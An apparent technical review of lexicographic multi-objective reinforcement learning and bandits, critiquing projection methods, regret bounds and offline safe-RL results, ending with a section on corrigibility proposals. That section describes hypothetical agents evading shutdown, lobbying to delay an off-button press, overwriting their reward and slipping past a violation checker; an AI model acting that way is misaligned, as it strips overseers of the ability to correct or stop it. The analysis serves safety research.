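With three or more objectives, projecting a gradient to satisfy one constraint can make it violate another. Suppose g1 = (1, 0, 0), g2 = (−1, 2, 0) and g3 = (1, −3, 4). Then g3 satisfies the constraint for objective 1 but violates the one for objective 2. Projecting g3 onto the half-space for objective 2 gives (−0.4, −0.2, 4), which violates the constraint for objective 1. A single pass, as in LPA with Δ = 0, would therefore end without an update, although (0, 0, 4) satisfies both constraints.

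Dykstra's projection algorithm, from the 1980s, finds the closest direction that satisfies every constraint. It cycles through the constraints, storing the last correction it made for each one and undoing that correction before projecting onto the same half-space again. In the example, the first entry is −0.4 after the first round, −0.08 after the second and −0.016 after the third, and the direction converges to (0, 0, 4). Repeated projection without undoing the corrections also converges to a direction that satisfies the constraints, but it may not be the closest one.

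The paper compares its speed with three general-purpose solvers in a navigation task with a varying number of goals, each of which is a separate objective. OSQP was the fastest of the three on average at every size:

| Goals | Dykstra's algorithm (ms) | OSQP (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 18.30 |
| 10 | 5.33 | 41.46 |
| 20 | 22.15 | 87.37 |
| 50 | 685.61 | 701.61 |
| 100 | 2,983.20 | 2,907.73 |

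The advantage is largest for short priority lists and disappears between 50 and 100 goals. All the solvers found the same direction to within a relative error of one in a million, so the choice of solver affects only speed.

### Choosing the objective at random

Projection can also leave no useful update. In the example where the agent picks a number x, J1 is 1 − x² and J2 is 5 + 4x. At x = 0.5, the gradients are −1 and 4. They point in opposite directions, so the only d that satisfies both constraints is zero, and training stops there instead of reaching the optimum at x = 0.

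LPPG-RL avoids this with "subproblem exploration". At each update it draws an integer N uniformly from 1 to M and considers only the top N objectives. It follows the gradient of objective N while protecting the objectives above it. If the only solution is zero, it lowers N by one and tries again.

With two objectives, at least half of the updates follow g1 directly. In the running example, these updates eliminate C while the others eliminate A, and the agent settles on B. In the example with x, every update follows g1, and x falls towards zero. The designer never has to decide when the agent has finished learning objective 1. However, an update for objective 1 does not account for the lower objectives and can undo progress on them, and updates for the lower objectives leave fewer for objective 1.

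### The navigation experiments

The paper's main tests use a simulated agent on a 10-by-10 map with a rectangular obstacle between the start and one or two goals. The first objective is to stay on the map, the second is to keep out of the obstacle, and the rest are to reach the goals in a given order. The researchers trained LPPG-RL with PPO for 1 million steps, with 10 random seeds per environment. They ran LPA, LPPO (Skalse and colleagues' version of PPO with multipliers) and LPPG-RL without random selection in the same way. The table lists the objectives each method failed by the paper's criteria.

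| Method | One goal | Two goals | Two goals, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | Obstacle | Second goal | Second goal |
| LPPO | Obstacle | Obstacle, second goal | Obstacle, second goal |
| LPPG-RL without random selection | Obstacle | First goal | First goal |
| LPPG-RL | None | None | None |

With one goal, the three other methods scored between 704 and 740 for reaching it, compared with 427 for LPPG-RL, but they went through the obstacle. With two goals, the version without random selection averaged 199 on the first goal and 604 on the second. That fits the running example, where an agent that always follows the lowest objective's gradient protects the higher ones without improving them. The paper also attributes the result to where the agent gathers experience. Most of it comes from near the low-priority goal, so gradient estimates for the other objectives become unreliable, and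 updates that harm those objectives can appear acceptable.

The results vary widely between runs. LPA's average on the second goal was 246 with a standard deviation of 604, so some of its runs probably did well. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves. They attribute LPA's failures to the difficulty of setting thresholds and LPPO's to its many settings, which they say can require a grid search. A better-tuned LPPO might have done better.

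LPPG-RL scores slightly low on the first objective, which gives the agent one point for each step on the map, up to 100 per episode. It averaged 98, 96 and 97 in the three environments, while LPPO averaged 100 in each. A strict lexicographic comparison of the averages would rank LPPO above LPPG-RL in all three, although LPPO hit the obstacle. The paper attributes the shortfall to leftover exploration noise and counts the objective as complete. This is reasonable, but it means that the evaluation applies a tolerance of up to 4 points.

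The same question arises in a larger test on Humanoid, a simulated body with 17 controlled joints, where the priorities were staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. The comparison was with ordinary PPO on the benchmark's default weighted sum, over 5 seeds and 7 million steps:

| Objective, in priority order | PPO with weighted sum | LPPG-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 571 ± 53 | 543 ± 30 |
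| Moving forward | 62 ± 22 | 108 ± 32 |
| Energy cost (lower is better) | 27 ± 3 | 16 ± 1 |

LPPG-RL did better on the second and third objectives but had a lower average on the first. The researchers attribute this to random selection, which devotes only part of the training to staying upright. The difference on the first objective is within the variation between runs, but the experiment gives no evidence that the method protects the top-priority objective better than fixed weights do.

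### What the convergence theorem allows

The paper's first theorem states that LPPG-RL converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It assumes that the critic learns much faster than the policy, that the learning rates shrink at the usual pace, and that each objective is smooth. It also limits the policy's learning rate. The limit comes from a lemma in the appendix about the change in objective i after one update:

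```
change in Ji   ≥   α (gi · d)  −  ½ Li α² |d|²

so Ji cannot fall if   α  ≤  2 (gi · d) / (Li · |d|²)
```

Here Li is the largest rate at which the gradient of objective i can change. The first term is the first-order gain and the second is the most that curvature can take away. The learning rate must satisfy the limit for each of the top N objectives. (The theorem's main statement covers all M objectives, but an update that ignores the lower ones can have a negative gi · d for them, which would make the limit negative.)

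If gi · d is zero for some objective, there is no gain to offset the loss, and the only learning rate that satisfies the limit is zero. This happens whenever the projection changes a gradient, because the closest allowed direction to a gradient outside the allowed set is always on the boundary of that set, where at least one gi · d is zero. In the running example, g1 · d = 0 × (−300) + (−5) × 0 = 0. The theorem therefore permits a positive learning rate only when the gradient of objective N already has a positive dot product with the gradient of every higher-priority objective, and in that case the update is the same as ordinary gradient ascent on objective N.

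The proof in the appendix does not fill this gap. It relies on the claim that a small enough positive step exists whenever d is not zero, but this does not follow when gi · d is zero. The theorem also requires the learning rates to have an infinite sum, which is impossible if the limit keeps forcing them to zero. Finally, the proof uses a convergence result for algorithms that maximize a single objective, whereas LPPG-RL keeps switching between several.

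The limit is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, J1 is linear in q and p, so the projected update leaves it unchanged at any step size. In the circle example, J1 falls at every step. A cone of positive Δ would make gi · d positive and allow a positive learning rate, but the designer would again have to set a parameter. A weaker result may also be provable for half-spaces. If the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum and the updates have bounded length, the total loss from curvature is also finite, and updates that follow g1 could make up for it.

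A second theorem bounds the change in each objective's return in a single update:

```
change in Ji  ≥  α (gi · d) / (1 − γ)  −  ( 2γ Ci / (1 − γ)² ) · √(η / 2)
```

The KL divergence between the old and new policies is at most η, and Ci is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage under the old policy's values. When gi · d is zero, the first term vanishes and the formula only limits how much Ji can fall. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and Ci = 0.01, it allows J1 to fall by about 14 in one update, out of a possible 100 in the running example. The proof also drops a second-order term, assuming the step is small, so the formula is only an approximate bound.

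### Noisy gradients and the optimiser

Both projection methods estimate gradients from samples, and noise in these estimates causes an error that smaller steps don't remove. In the earlier example, the true g1 at x = 0.1 is −0.2. If the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is positive about 42% of the time. LPPG-RL then finds no conflict, and if it has drawn N = 2, it takes a full step along g2. With a learning rate of 0.01, that step raises x by 0.04, while an average step along g1 lowers x by only 0.002.

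These opposing effects balance at about x = 0.26, where J1 is 0.93 instead of 1. Lowering the learning rate scales both effects equally, so the balance point stays the same. Reducing the noise by a factor of ten moves it to about x = 0.07, but takes about a hundred times as much data per update. *LPPG-RL* acknowledges in a remark that noise and finite samples bias the search, and that in practice the algorithm typically settles at a local stationary point.

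The optimiser, the procedure that turns a gradient into a parameter change, can also undo the projection. Tercan and Prabhu used Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by that parameter's recent gradient sizes. Suppose g1 = (3, 4) and the projected update is (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to g1 because 3 × 3.2 − 4 × 2.4 = 0. Adam's first step changes both parameters by the same amount, so its direction is (1, −1). Its dot product with g1 is 3 − 4 = −1, so J1 falls. The guarantees for both methods assume that the parameters move in exactly the projected direction. An implementation could instead project the update after Adam has rescaled it.

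The experiments on both methods used small networks, with one hidden layer of 128 units for the maze policies and three hidden layers of 64 units for LPPG-RL, even on Humanoid. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a related projection to models that generate text. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a completion and then learns from a teacher's predictions for each token (a word or part of a word). The paper's method uses several fixed teachers, called specialists, and a ranked list of rewards. For each completion, it selects the specialist for the highest-priority reward on which the completion falls short. If that specialist's correction to a token opposes a higher-priority specialist's correction, the method projects the selected specialist's correction.

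This projection acts on the corrections to individual tokens rather than on the gradients of expected rewards. It therefore protects agreement with the higher-priority specialist, but protects the reward only to the extent that the specialist's corrections raise it.

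## How much data a priority order needs

Convergence in the limit places no restriction on what an agent does in a finite run. An agent that always takes C for its first billion steps, and only then starts filtered Q-learning, still converges to B. If training stops earlier, the agent never stops taking C. Two measures describe finite runs:

- Regret is the total shortfall, over the whole run, against always acting optimally. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.
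- Sample complexity is the number of trials a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, for example to name the best action with 95% probability.

Most results of this kind concern bandits, which are problems with a single state. In each round the agent picks an action and receives a noisy reward, and the choice has no later consequences. Without discounting, the running example is a bandit. Some theorems assume average rewards between 0 and 1, and the example meets this assumption if the task rewards are divided by 10. The averages on the two objectives are then (1, 0.2) for A, (1, 0.5) for B and (0.95, 0.9) for C.

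### Telling a loss of 0.05 from noise

Suppose each observation of objective 1 has noise with a standard deviation of 1. After n trials each of B and C, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n).

| Trials of each action | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that C looks better than B on objective 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 36% |
| 800 | 0.05 | 16% |
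| 3,200 | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| 12,800 | 0.0125 | 0.003% |

The agent must recognise that A and B tie, as well as rank B above C. With a tolerance of half the gap, 0.025, its estimates must put C more than 0.025 below B, and A and B no more than 0.025 apart. This leaves half the room for error that ranking alone does, so the agent needs four times as many trials for the same confidence. At 12,800 trials of each action, it still wrongly keeps C about 2% of the time and wrongly separates A from B about 5% of the time. Using objective 2 before then is risky, because C scores best on the task whenever it passes the filter.

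The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap. An action that ignores one correction in a thousand has a gap of 0.001, so reaching the same confidence takes 2,500 times as many trials as with a gap of 0.05, or 32 million of each action.

Less noise makes the problem much easier. If the agent sees exactly whether it obeyed each correction, and A and B never fail, a single lapse proves that an action is worse than A and B. C has a 95% chance of lapsing at least once within 59 corrections, and an action that ignores one correction in a thousand has the same chance within about 3,000. If even the best action sometimes fails, a single lapse is no longer proof.

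### Why no finite sample proves a tie

Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, point out a difficulty that more data does not remove. Suppose that after many trials the averages of A and B on objective 1 agree to within 0.001. If the true values are equal, B is lexicographically optimal. If A is better by 0.0001, A is. Further trials narrow the range of possible differences but never exclude a small enough one. The agent can become confident that B is better at the task, but never that B is lexicographically optimal. (The gap condition on the tolerance avoids this by assuming that any smaller difference is zero.)

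Small gaps matter less for regret, because choosing B when A is better by 0.0001 adds only 0.0001 per round on objective 1. Hüyük and Tekin define priority-based regret, which counts an action's shortfall only on the first objective where it falls short, and priority-free regret, which counts every objective and treats gains as negative regret. The table shows both per round and adds an action D with averages (0.95, 0.1).

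| Action | Priority-based regret | Priority-free regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0.05, 0) | (0.05, −0.4) |
| D | (0.05, 0) | (0.05, 0.4) |

Priority-based regret does not distinguish C from D, although D is far worse at the task. Priority-free regret does distinguish them, but gains in some rounds can offset losses in others. For example, three rounds of C cancel the task regret from four rounds of A, so low regret on objective 2 is hard to interpret without the regret on objective 1.

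### What prior knowledge is worth

Hüyük and Tekin analyse three levels of prior knowledge. In the first, the agent knows the best action's exact averages, here (1, 0.5), and its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. It checks whether each action's averages are above or below these targets on every objective. C's task average of 0.9 is above B's 0.5, so the agent can reject C using this difference of 0.4 instead of the 0.05 difference on objective 1. C contributes about 340 to the regret bound for objective 1, compared with about 4,200 if the agent used objective 1 alone.

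In the second case, the agent knows only a level between the best and next-best actions' averages for each objective. Regret is still bounded, but a high task reward no longer counts as evidence against an action. With a level of 0.975 on objective 1, C's contribution rises to about 18,800.

In the third case, the agent has no such knowledge. It treats two actions as possibly tied if their confidence intervals overlap, either directly or through a chain of other actions. It explores until the intervals are narrower than a set width, then picks the most promising action on the last objective. With high probability, priority-based regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Good algorithms for ordinary bandits achieve about √T. For a million rounds, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000. The proof does not extend to priority-free regret, because the chain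 limits the loss only on the first objective where the chosen action falls short.

In one test, the three actions had averages of (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), and each run lasted 100,000 rounds. The priority-based regrets, averaged over 100 runs, were:

| Agent | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the best action's averages | 12 | 333 |
| No prior knowledge, width 0.1 | 764 | 723 |
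| No prior knowledge, width 0.32 | 9,820 | 53 |

The last agent chose the third action about 98% of the time, and always choosing it would lose 10,000 on objective 1. The agent's width exceeded the gap of 0.1, so the third action passed the first filter and won on the second objective. The experiment did not use the theorem's width because the initial exploration would have taken too long. With the theorem's settings for 100,000 rounds, the algorithm needs about 350,000 trials of each remaining action.

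### How a known trade-off settles ties

Hüyük and Tekin left open whether a lexicographic learner could match the √T rate. *Multiple Trade-offs* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) achieves that rate for linear bandits, where d numbers describe each action and the average reward on each objective is a weighted sum of those numbers. Trying one action therefore gives information about the others. Regret grows as roughly d√T on the general measure, which counts every objective.

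This line of work assumes a limit, w, on how much an action can gain on a lower objective for each unit it loses on a higher one, compared with the lexicographically best action:

```
gain on objective i  ≤  w · (largest loss on any higher objective)

for every action and every i ≥ 2
```

C gains 0.4 on the task and loses 0.05 on obeying, so w is 8. With the original task rewards, w would be 80, which is also the smallest sufficient weight in the single-reward reduction. With two objectives, w always equals that weight. A finite w exists whenever there are finitely many actions, but it may not exist when actions are continuous. In the earlier example with a number x, the ratio of gain to loss is 4/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

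An agent that knows w can settle ties without proving that they are exact. If A were the best action, B would have to be worse than A on obeying by at least 0.3/8 = 0.0375 to offset its advantage of 0.3 on the task. Once the agent has enough data to show that B's loss on obeying is smaller than this, it can reject A.

### Eliminating actions while keeping regret low

*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms designed to keep regret low during learning and to identify the best action at the end with high probability. Each keeps a list of candidate actions, tries the one with the most uncertain estimates, and drops any that are clearly worse.

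LexElim-Out finishes with objective 1 before starting on objective 2. The designer must specify how many actions tie for best at each stage, because the algorithm uses that number to determine when to move on. LexElim-In checks every objective in every round and needs w instead of these counts.

In the running example, with noise of standard deviation 1 and 95% confidence, the published confidence formula removes C after about 117,000 trials of each action. This is more than the 12,800 above because the formula has to hold for all actions, objectives and times at once. LexElim-Out then removes A immediately. LexElim-In removes C at the same point but keeps A for about 1.05 million trials, because it uses a much wider margin on objective 2 to allow for w = 8.

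LexElim-In does better when the objectives agree. If C's task average were 0.1 instead of 0.9, no action would gain on the task by losing on obeying, so w would be zero. The algorithm would remove C after about 1,400 trials for its poor task performance. In the paper's simulations with three objectives and 10 to 30 actions, LexElim-In needed the fewest samples, and its lead grew with the number of actions. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the gaps being twice as large on the lower objectives as on the first.

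The title refers to a proved minimum regret for single-objective bandits. LexElim-In can have lower regret because that minimum applies to learners that see only one reward and do not know w. In the worst case, LexElim-In's regret on objective 1 after t rounds with K actions still grows as about √(Kt).

The published regret bound for LexElim-Out is too low on objective 2. It counts only the trials of A needed to detect A's gap of 0.3 on the task, about 9,400 by the paper's formula. But the algorithm ignores the task until it has removed C, and by then it has tried A about 117,000 times. If C's task average were 0.5, like B's, the bound would be about 2,800, but A alone would add 0.3 × 117,000, or about 35,000, to the regret.

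### What the trade-off costs on lower objectives

Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, study actions that are tables of numbers, such as one describing a combination of a flight and a hotel. An unknown table of weights determines the reward on each objective. The paper assumes that each weight table has low rank, meaning that r row patterns and r column patterns are enough to build it. For m objectives and tables of size d1 × d2, the bound is:

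```
regret on objective i  ≤  about  (1 + w + … + w^(i−1)) · √m · (d1 + d2) · r · √T
```

When the d1 × d2 tables have low rank r, the regret depends on (d1 + d2)r instead of d1·d2. For 50 × 50 tables of rank 2, that is 200 instead of 2,500.

The factor in w comes from the filters. An action that barely passes the first filter can score high enough on objective 2 that the second filter removes the best action, so a plain tolerance gives no bound for objective 3. The new algorithm prevents this by widening each filter in proportion to w, which also increases the permitted loss. For w = 8, the factor is 1 on objective 1, 9 on objective 2 and 73 on objective 3. With a factor of 9, reaching the same bound on average regret takes 81 times as many rounds as with a factor of 1.

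Xue and colleagues also analyse a fixed weighted sum with a weight of (1 + w)^(m−i) on objective i. Its regret factor is 1 + (1 + w) + … + (1 + w)^(m−1) for every objective, without the √m. With three objectives and w = 8, the factors, including √m where it applies, are:

| Objective | Lexicographic filters | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 91 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 91 |
| 3 | 126 | 91 |

The filters have a much better guarantee on the first objective but a worse one on the last. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with three objectives, the weighted sum had the lowest regret on objectives 2 and 3. The lexicographic algorithm took about 4 seconds per run and the weighted sum took 228, but this is because the lexicographic algorithm updates its estimates from the latest observation instead of refitting them to all the data.

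Both algorithms need w, and a designer who knows w already knows a weight that makes the single-reward reduction work. In *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2025) relax this requirement for two objectives, but regret then grows faster. They consider infinitely many actions, where similar actions have similar rewards. They prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound in its dependence on w and T, so no algorithm can improve that dependence in this setting.

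### From one state to many

In an MDP, an action also affects which states come next, so the agent has more to learn. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, bound regret for linear MDPs. In these, d known features describe each state and action, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features. A table with a separate entry for every state and action is a special case, in which d is the number of entries. For K episodes of H steps, the bound is:

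```
regret on objective i  ≤  about  (1 + w + … + w^(i−1)) · ( d H² √K  +  ε d H² K )
```

Here ε measures how far the environment departs from the linear model. Suppose d is 10, H is 20 and each reward is at most 1, so an episode's return is at most 20. If ε is zero and we ignore constants and logarithms, guaranteeing an average shortfall of 1 on objective 1 takes d²H⁴ = 16 million episodes. With w = 8, the same guarantee on objective 2 takes about 1.3 billion episodes. These are upper bounds, so an agent may need far fewer episodes.

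The term with ε grows in proportion to K, so more episodes don't reduce its effect on the average shortfall. If ε is 0.001, the term allows a permanent shortfall of 4 points per episode on objective 1. On objective 2 it allows 36, which is more than the whole return, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

### Learning from logged data

All of these learners have to try bad actions in order to reject them. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training on a fixed log of past behaviour. *LexiSafe* applies this to safety in two phases, both of which update the same policy network:

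1. In the safety phase, the policy learns to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that led to lower cost than expected.
2. In the reward phase, it gives more weight to logged actions with higher reward than expected. A Lagrange multiplier penalises cost when the estimated cost exceeds a budget κ.

Both phases require the policy to stay close to the logged behaviour, because the data say little about other actions.

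As formally defined, the second phase maximises reward over all policies whose cost is at most κ. This constrains the cost without giving it strict priority, which would require setting κ to the lowest attainable cost. In the discounted running example, with the shortfall in obedience as the cost, setting κ to 2 again leads the agent to take C 40% of the time, even if the first phase has already found a policy with no cost.

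The paper bounds the cost after the first phase:

```
cost  ≤  κ  +  about  c_max · √( C · P · L ) / ( (1 − γ)² · √N )
```

Here c_max is the largest cost per step, P is the number of network parameters, L is the number of layers and N is the number of logged steps. The formula omits logarithmic terms. C measures how well the log covers the policy. If the logged behaviour takes B in 1% of steps, C is 100 for a policy that always takes B. If the log never contains B, no finite C exists for that policy. A similar bound limits the shortfall in reward after the second phase.

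Together, the two bounds give a sample complexity for an error of ε on both cost and reward:

```
N  ≈  (1 / (1 − γ))⁴ / ε²  ·  P · L  ·  max( c_max² · C_safe ,  r_max² · C_perf )
```

C_safe and C_perf are the coverage figures for the two phases, and r_max is the largest reward per step. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, the first factor is 1.6 billion before multiplying by the network size. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how data needs scale than for choosing a dataset size. With several ranked costs, the cost term grows in proportion to the number of phases.

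The cost bound applies only to the policy after the first phase. The second phase changes the same network, and no theorem limits the cost of the final policy. The multiplier is supposed to prevent an increase, but the paper suggests estimating the policy's cost from batches of the logged data. Those data come from the logged behaviour, so the estimate may be wrong if the new policy acts differently.

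*LexiSafe* was tested on 12 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline reinforcement learning. Costs are relative to the budget, so a value below 1 counts as safe. Three of the six methods were safe on every task:

| Method | Safety Gymnasium, 5 tasks (reward, cost) | Bullet Safety Gym, 7 tasks (reward, cost) |
|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77, 0.15 | 0.54, 0.23 |
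| FISOR | 0.46, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.01 |

LexiSafe had the highest average reward of all six methods and stayed within budget, which is what its second phase aims for. Ranked strictly by cost and then by reward, it would come last of these three on both groups of tasks. On the HalfCheetah task, LexiSafe and LSPC-O both scored 0.97 for reward, but LexiSafe's cost was 0.69 and LSPC-O's was 0.10. The paper treats any cost below 1 as equally acceptable.

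The driving experiment with separate costs for crashing and speeding also compared LexiSafe with a weighted sum. The researchers fixed the weight on speeding at 1 and raised the weight on crashing as high as 5,000, but no setting matched LexiSafe's safety. In a known finite environment, a large enough weight always gives the right order, so the failure probably comes from learning with limited data.

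## What the results mean for training agents that put corrigibility first

The experiments described so far made avoiding crashes, obstacles or damage the first objective, and none of them trained an agent to accept correction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the most explicit plan for training such an agent. It replaces the usual single reward with five utilities in order of priority, and Nayebi proves several theorems about an agent that maximises their weighted sum.

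### An assistant that waits for permission

Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a corrigible agent in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked. It should not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and it should not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it. Any sub-agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

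Nayebi studies these requirements in a one-round game, in which an assistant and a human each observe part of a hidden situation. The assistant sends a message and makes one of three moves. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to reply "on" or "off". Or it can shut itself down. Five utilities score the result:

| Priority | Utility | Value |
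|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of unrelated goals, from −1 to 0 |
| 5 | Task | Usefulness of the outcome, from −B to B |

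The assistant maximises a sum with weights α1 to α5, each smaller than the one before. The weights must also satisfy three conditions, in which c is the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty:

```
α1  >  α3 + α4/2 + B·α5
α3  >  α4/2 + B·α5
α4  >  (2B / c) · α5
```

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 qualify. An assistant that acts at once instead of waiting loses 200 on deference and can gain at most 100 on truthfulness, 40 on impact and 2 on the task, so waiting is better by at least 58.

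This is the reduction to a single reward, with a sufficiently large weight. Deference and truthfulness can each only be +1 or −1, so the designer fixes the gap between each one's two values at 2, whatever the environment's probabilities are. The impact penalty has no fixed gap. The paper calls c the "smallest negative value", but the proof needs the penalty closest to zero. If an action had an impact of 0.01, its penalty would be 0.4, and a task gain of up to 2 could outweigh it.

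The off-switch theorem states that every optimal assistant waits whenever it can, tells the truth, keeps its impact at zero and then does as well as possible on the task. It holds for any human, even an irrational or badly informed one, because the utility for waiting does not depend on the reply. It assumes that the assistant knows the utilities exactly and that a truthful message with zero impact is always available. The rules of the game make an "off" reply take effect, so the theorem shows that the assistant will ask for permission but only assumes that it will obey the answer.

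The proof doesn't use the second utility, which is always zero as printed. Under the definition, the switch works if waiting and hearing "off" leads to a shutdown state. But any state this sequence leads to is also defined as a shutdown state, so every switch counts as working. A designer would need an independent test of whether the assistant has stopped.

Nayebi motivates the five utilities with an impossibility result. No single reward can meet Soares's requirements in every environment where shutdown ends all reward, some catastrophic states give a positive reward, and one action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one. Nayebi presents separate utilities as the solution, but then adds them into one weighted sum. The theorems avoid the impossibility because the first utility rewards waiting and the game has no action that overwrites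 the reward. An agent that could overwrite the weighted sum would still have a reason to do so.

A perfectly corrigible assistant can still produce a bad outcome. If an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the human approves everything, the outcome is worth −2. Nayebi proves that the expected task utility is at least zero if the human always switches the assistant off when that is better, and if an immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

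### Learned utilities and many rounds

A real system would have to learn its utilities. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the chance that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact:

```
chance of failure  ≤  (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model) · (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3)
```

Here ε_ctrl is the policy's shortfall from the best achievable sum, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned sum. The margins by which the weights meet the three conditions are Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3, and they equal 58, 58 and 2 for the weights above. With a perfect policy, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires ε_model to be below about 0.0047 on a sum that can reach 151, or about one part in 32,000. The abstract describes learning each utility to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error bound to hold for every possible history, including those unlike anything in the training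 data.

The third theorem covers T rounds with a discount factor γ. The assistant can now create sub-agents, which inherit the five utilities by construction. The theorem requires each margin to be larger than

```
ε0  =  2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ),     where  B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B·α5
```

because the proof allows a single disobedient act to change all later rewards by the largest possible amount. According to Nayebi, suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best, and designers must clip the rewards beyond that. However, this checks each condition separately, and raising one weight tightens the others. The third margin needs α4 to be above ε0. The second margin and the order of the weights then put α3 and α2 above ε0 as well, and the first margin puts α1 above 2ε0. B_max is therefore more than 5ε0, which is consistent with the definition of ε0 only if γ is below 1/11. Clipping every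 round's reward cannot help once γ reaches 1/2. A margin is a difference between two rewards in the same round, so it is at most twice the largest reward, and ε0 is then at least that large.

Designers usually choose a discount factor close to 1, where the theorem does not apply and the agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose γ is 0.99, the human will reply "off" if asked now, and the human would approve everything later if this moment passed. Suppose also that the deference reward is zero after a shutdown, as its definition suggests. Waiting then gives a total reward of 1. Acting at once gives −1 now and +1 in every later round, for a discounted total of −1 + 99 = 98. An agent that maximises its deference reward would therefore evade the shutdown. The designer can remove this incentive by continuing to give +1 per round after a shutdown that the human ordered, which raises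 the value of waiting to 100.

Very small discount factors satisfy the margin condition but weaken the error bound, which multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1). At γ = 0.05, this factor is 168,421 for five rounds. An agent that discounts the future this heavily loses almost nothing by disobeying in the last round, so even a tiny planning error can allow that disobedience.

The theorem's other two claims are also weak. One concerns a "control meter" that measures humans' loss of control from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs and no move raises the meter on average, the chance that it passes 0.9 within ten rounds is at most about 96%. The other guarantees a net benefit to the human, but only if the expected task utility of every safe round equals its maximum, B, and all errors are zero.

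### Why no program can check every agent

These theorems assume that the agent still has its five utilities, but an attacker might replace them. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can tell whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. Given any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P stops, so a perfect checker of agents could also tell whether any program stops. Nayebi's result rules out a checker that works for all agents over unlimited time, but someone could still prove that a particular agent is corrigible.

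A checker can simulate an agent many times over a fixed number of steps and count the violations. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within those steps, and proves that this check takes a reasonable amount of computing time. But the checker in the proof accepts any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. Catching rarer violations takes a lower cutoff and more runs, and no finite number of runs can establish that the chance is exactly zero.

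### Proposals that do not rank objectives

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) changes the agent's goal so that it has no reason to resist correction. In the paper's example, an agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides to end petrol production and presses a button, after which each petrol car earns −2. The agent can divert a tenth of its production into lobbying to delay the press. In the simulation, if each round of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the button is never pressed during the factory's 25-step life.

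Adjusting the rewards can remove the incentive to lobby, but only at an exact value. With a lobbying power of 0.6 steps, the agent stops lobbying if electric cars earn 2.0 after the press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Holtman builds on Stuart Armstrong's idea of having the agent compute the balancing amount when the button is pressed. He proves that the resulting safety layer meets all five of Soares's requirements in a large set of non-hostile environments. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and does not learn, so the result does not cover the learning problems that most lexicographic papers address.

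A strict order would not stop the lobbying by itself. If the first reward only penalises building petrol cars after the button is pressed, the agent can lobby to delay the press without breaking any rule, and it does so because the delay serves its second objective. The designer would have to make the first reward penalise lobbying and every other way of influencing the decision. Holtman's approach does not need such a list, but it is not a complete solution. Holtman reports that later work found an agent that meets all the requirements and is still less corrigible than people would want.

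Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also modifies the goal. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal at no cost, and pursues that prediction one step at a time. Since the prediction already includes whatever the agent could gain by preventing updates, preventing them brings no advantage. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in small grid environments and in language models given the method as a prompt.

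Another proposal, by Elliott Thornley, gives the agent incomplete preferences. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the agent is neutral between running for a shorter or a longer time. This violates the completeness axiom of utility theory, rather than the continuity axiom that a strict order violates.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) drops the second objective. The agent's only goal is to empower its principal, the person or group in charge of it, to understand, guide and correct it. The agent does useful work because following instructions is part of that goal. If the principal asks for pictures of cats, the agent draws them, since ignoring even one instruction would reduce the principal's control.

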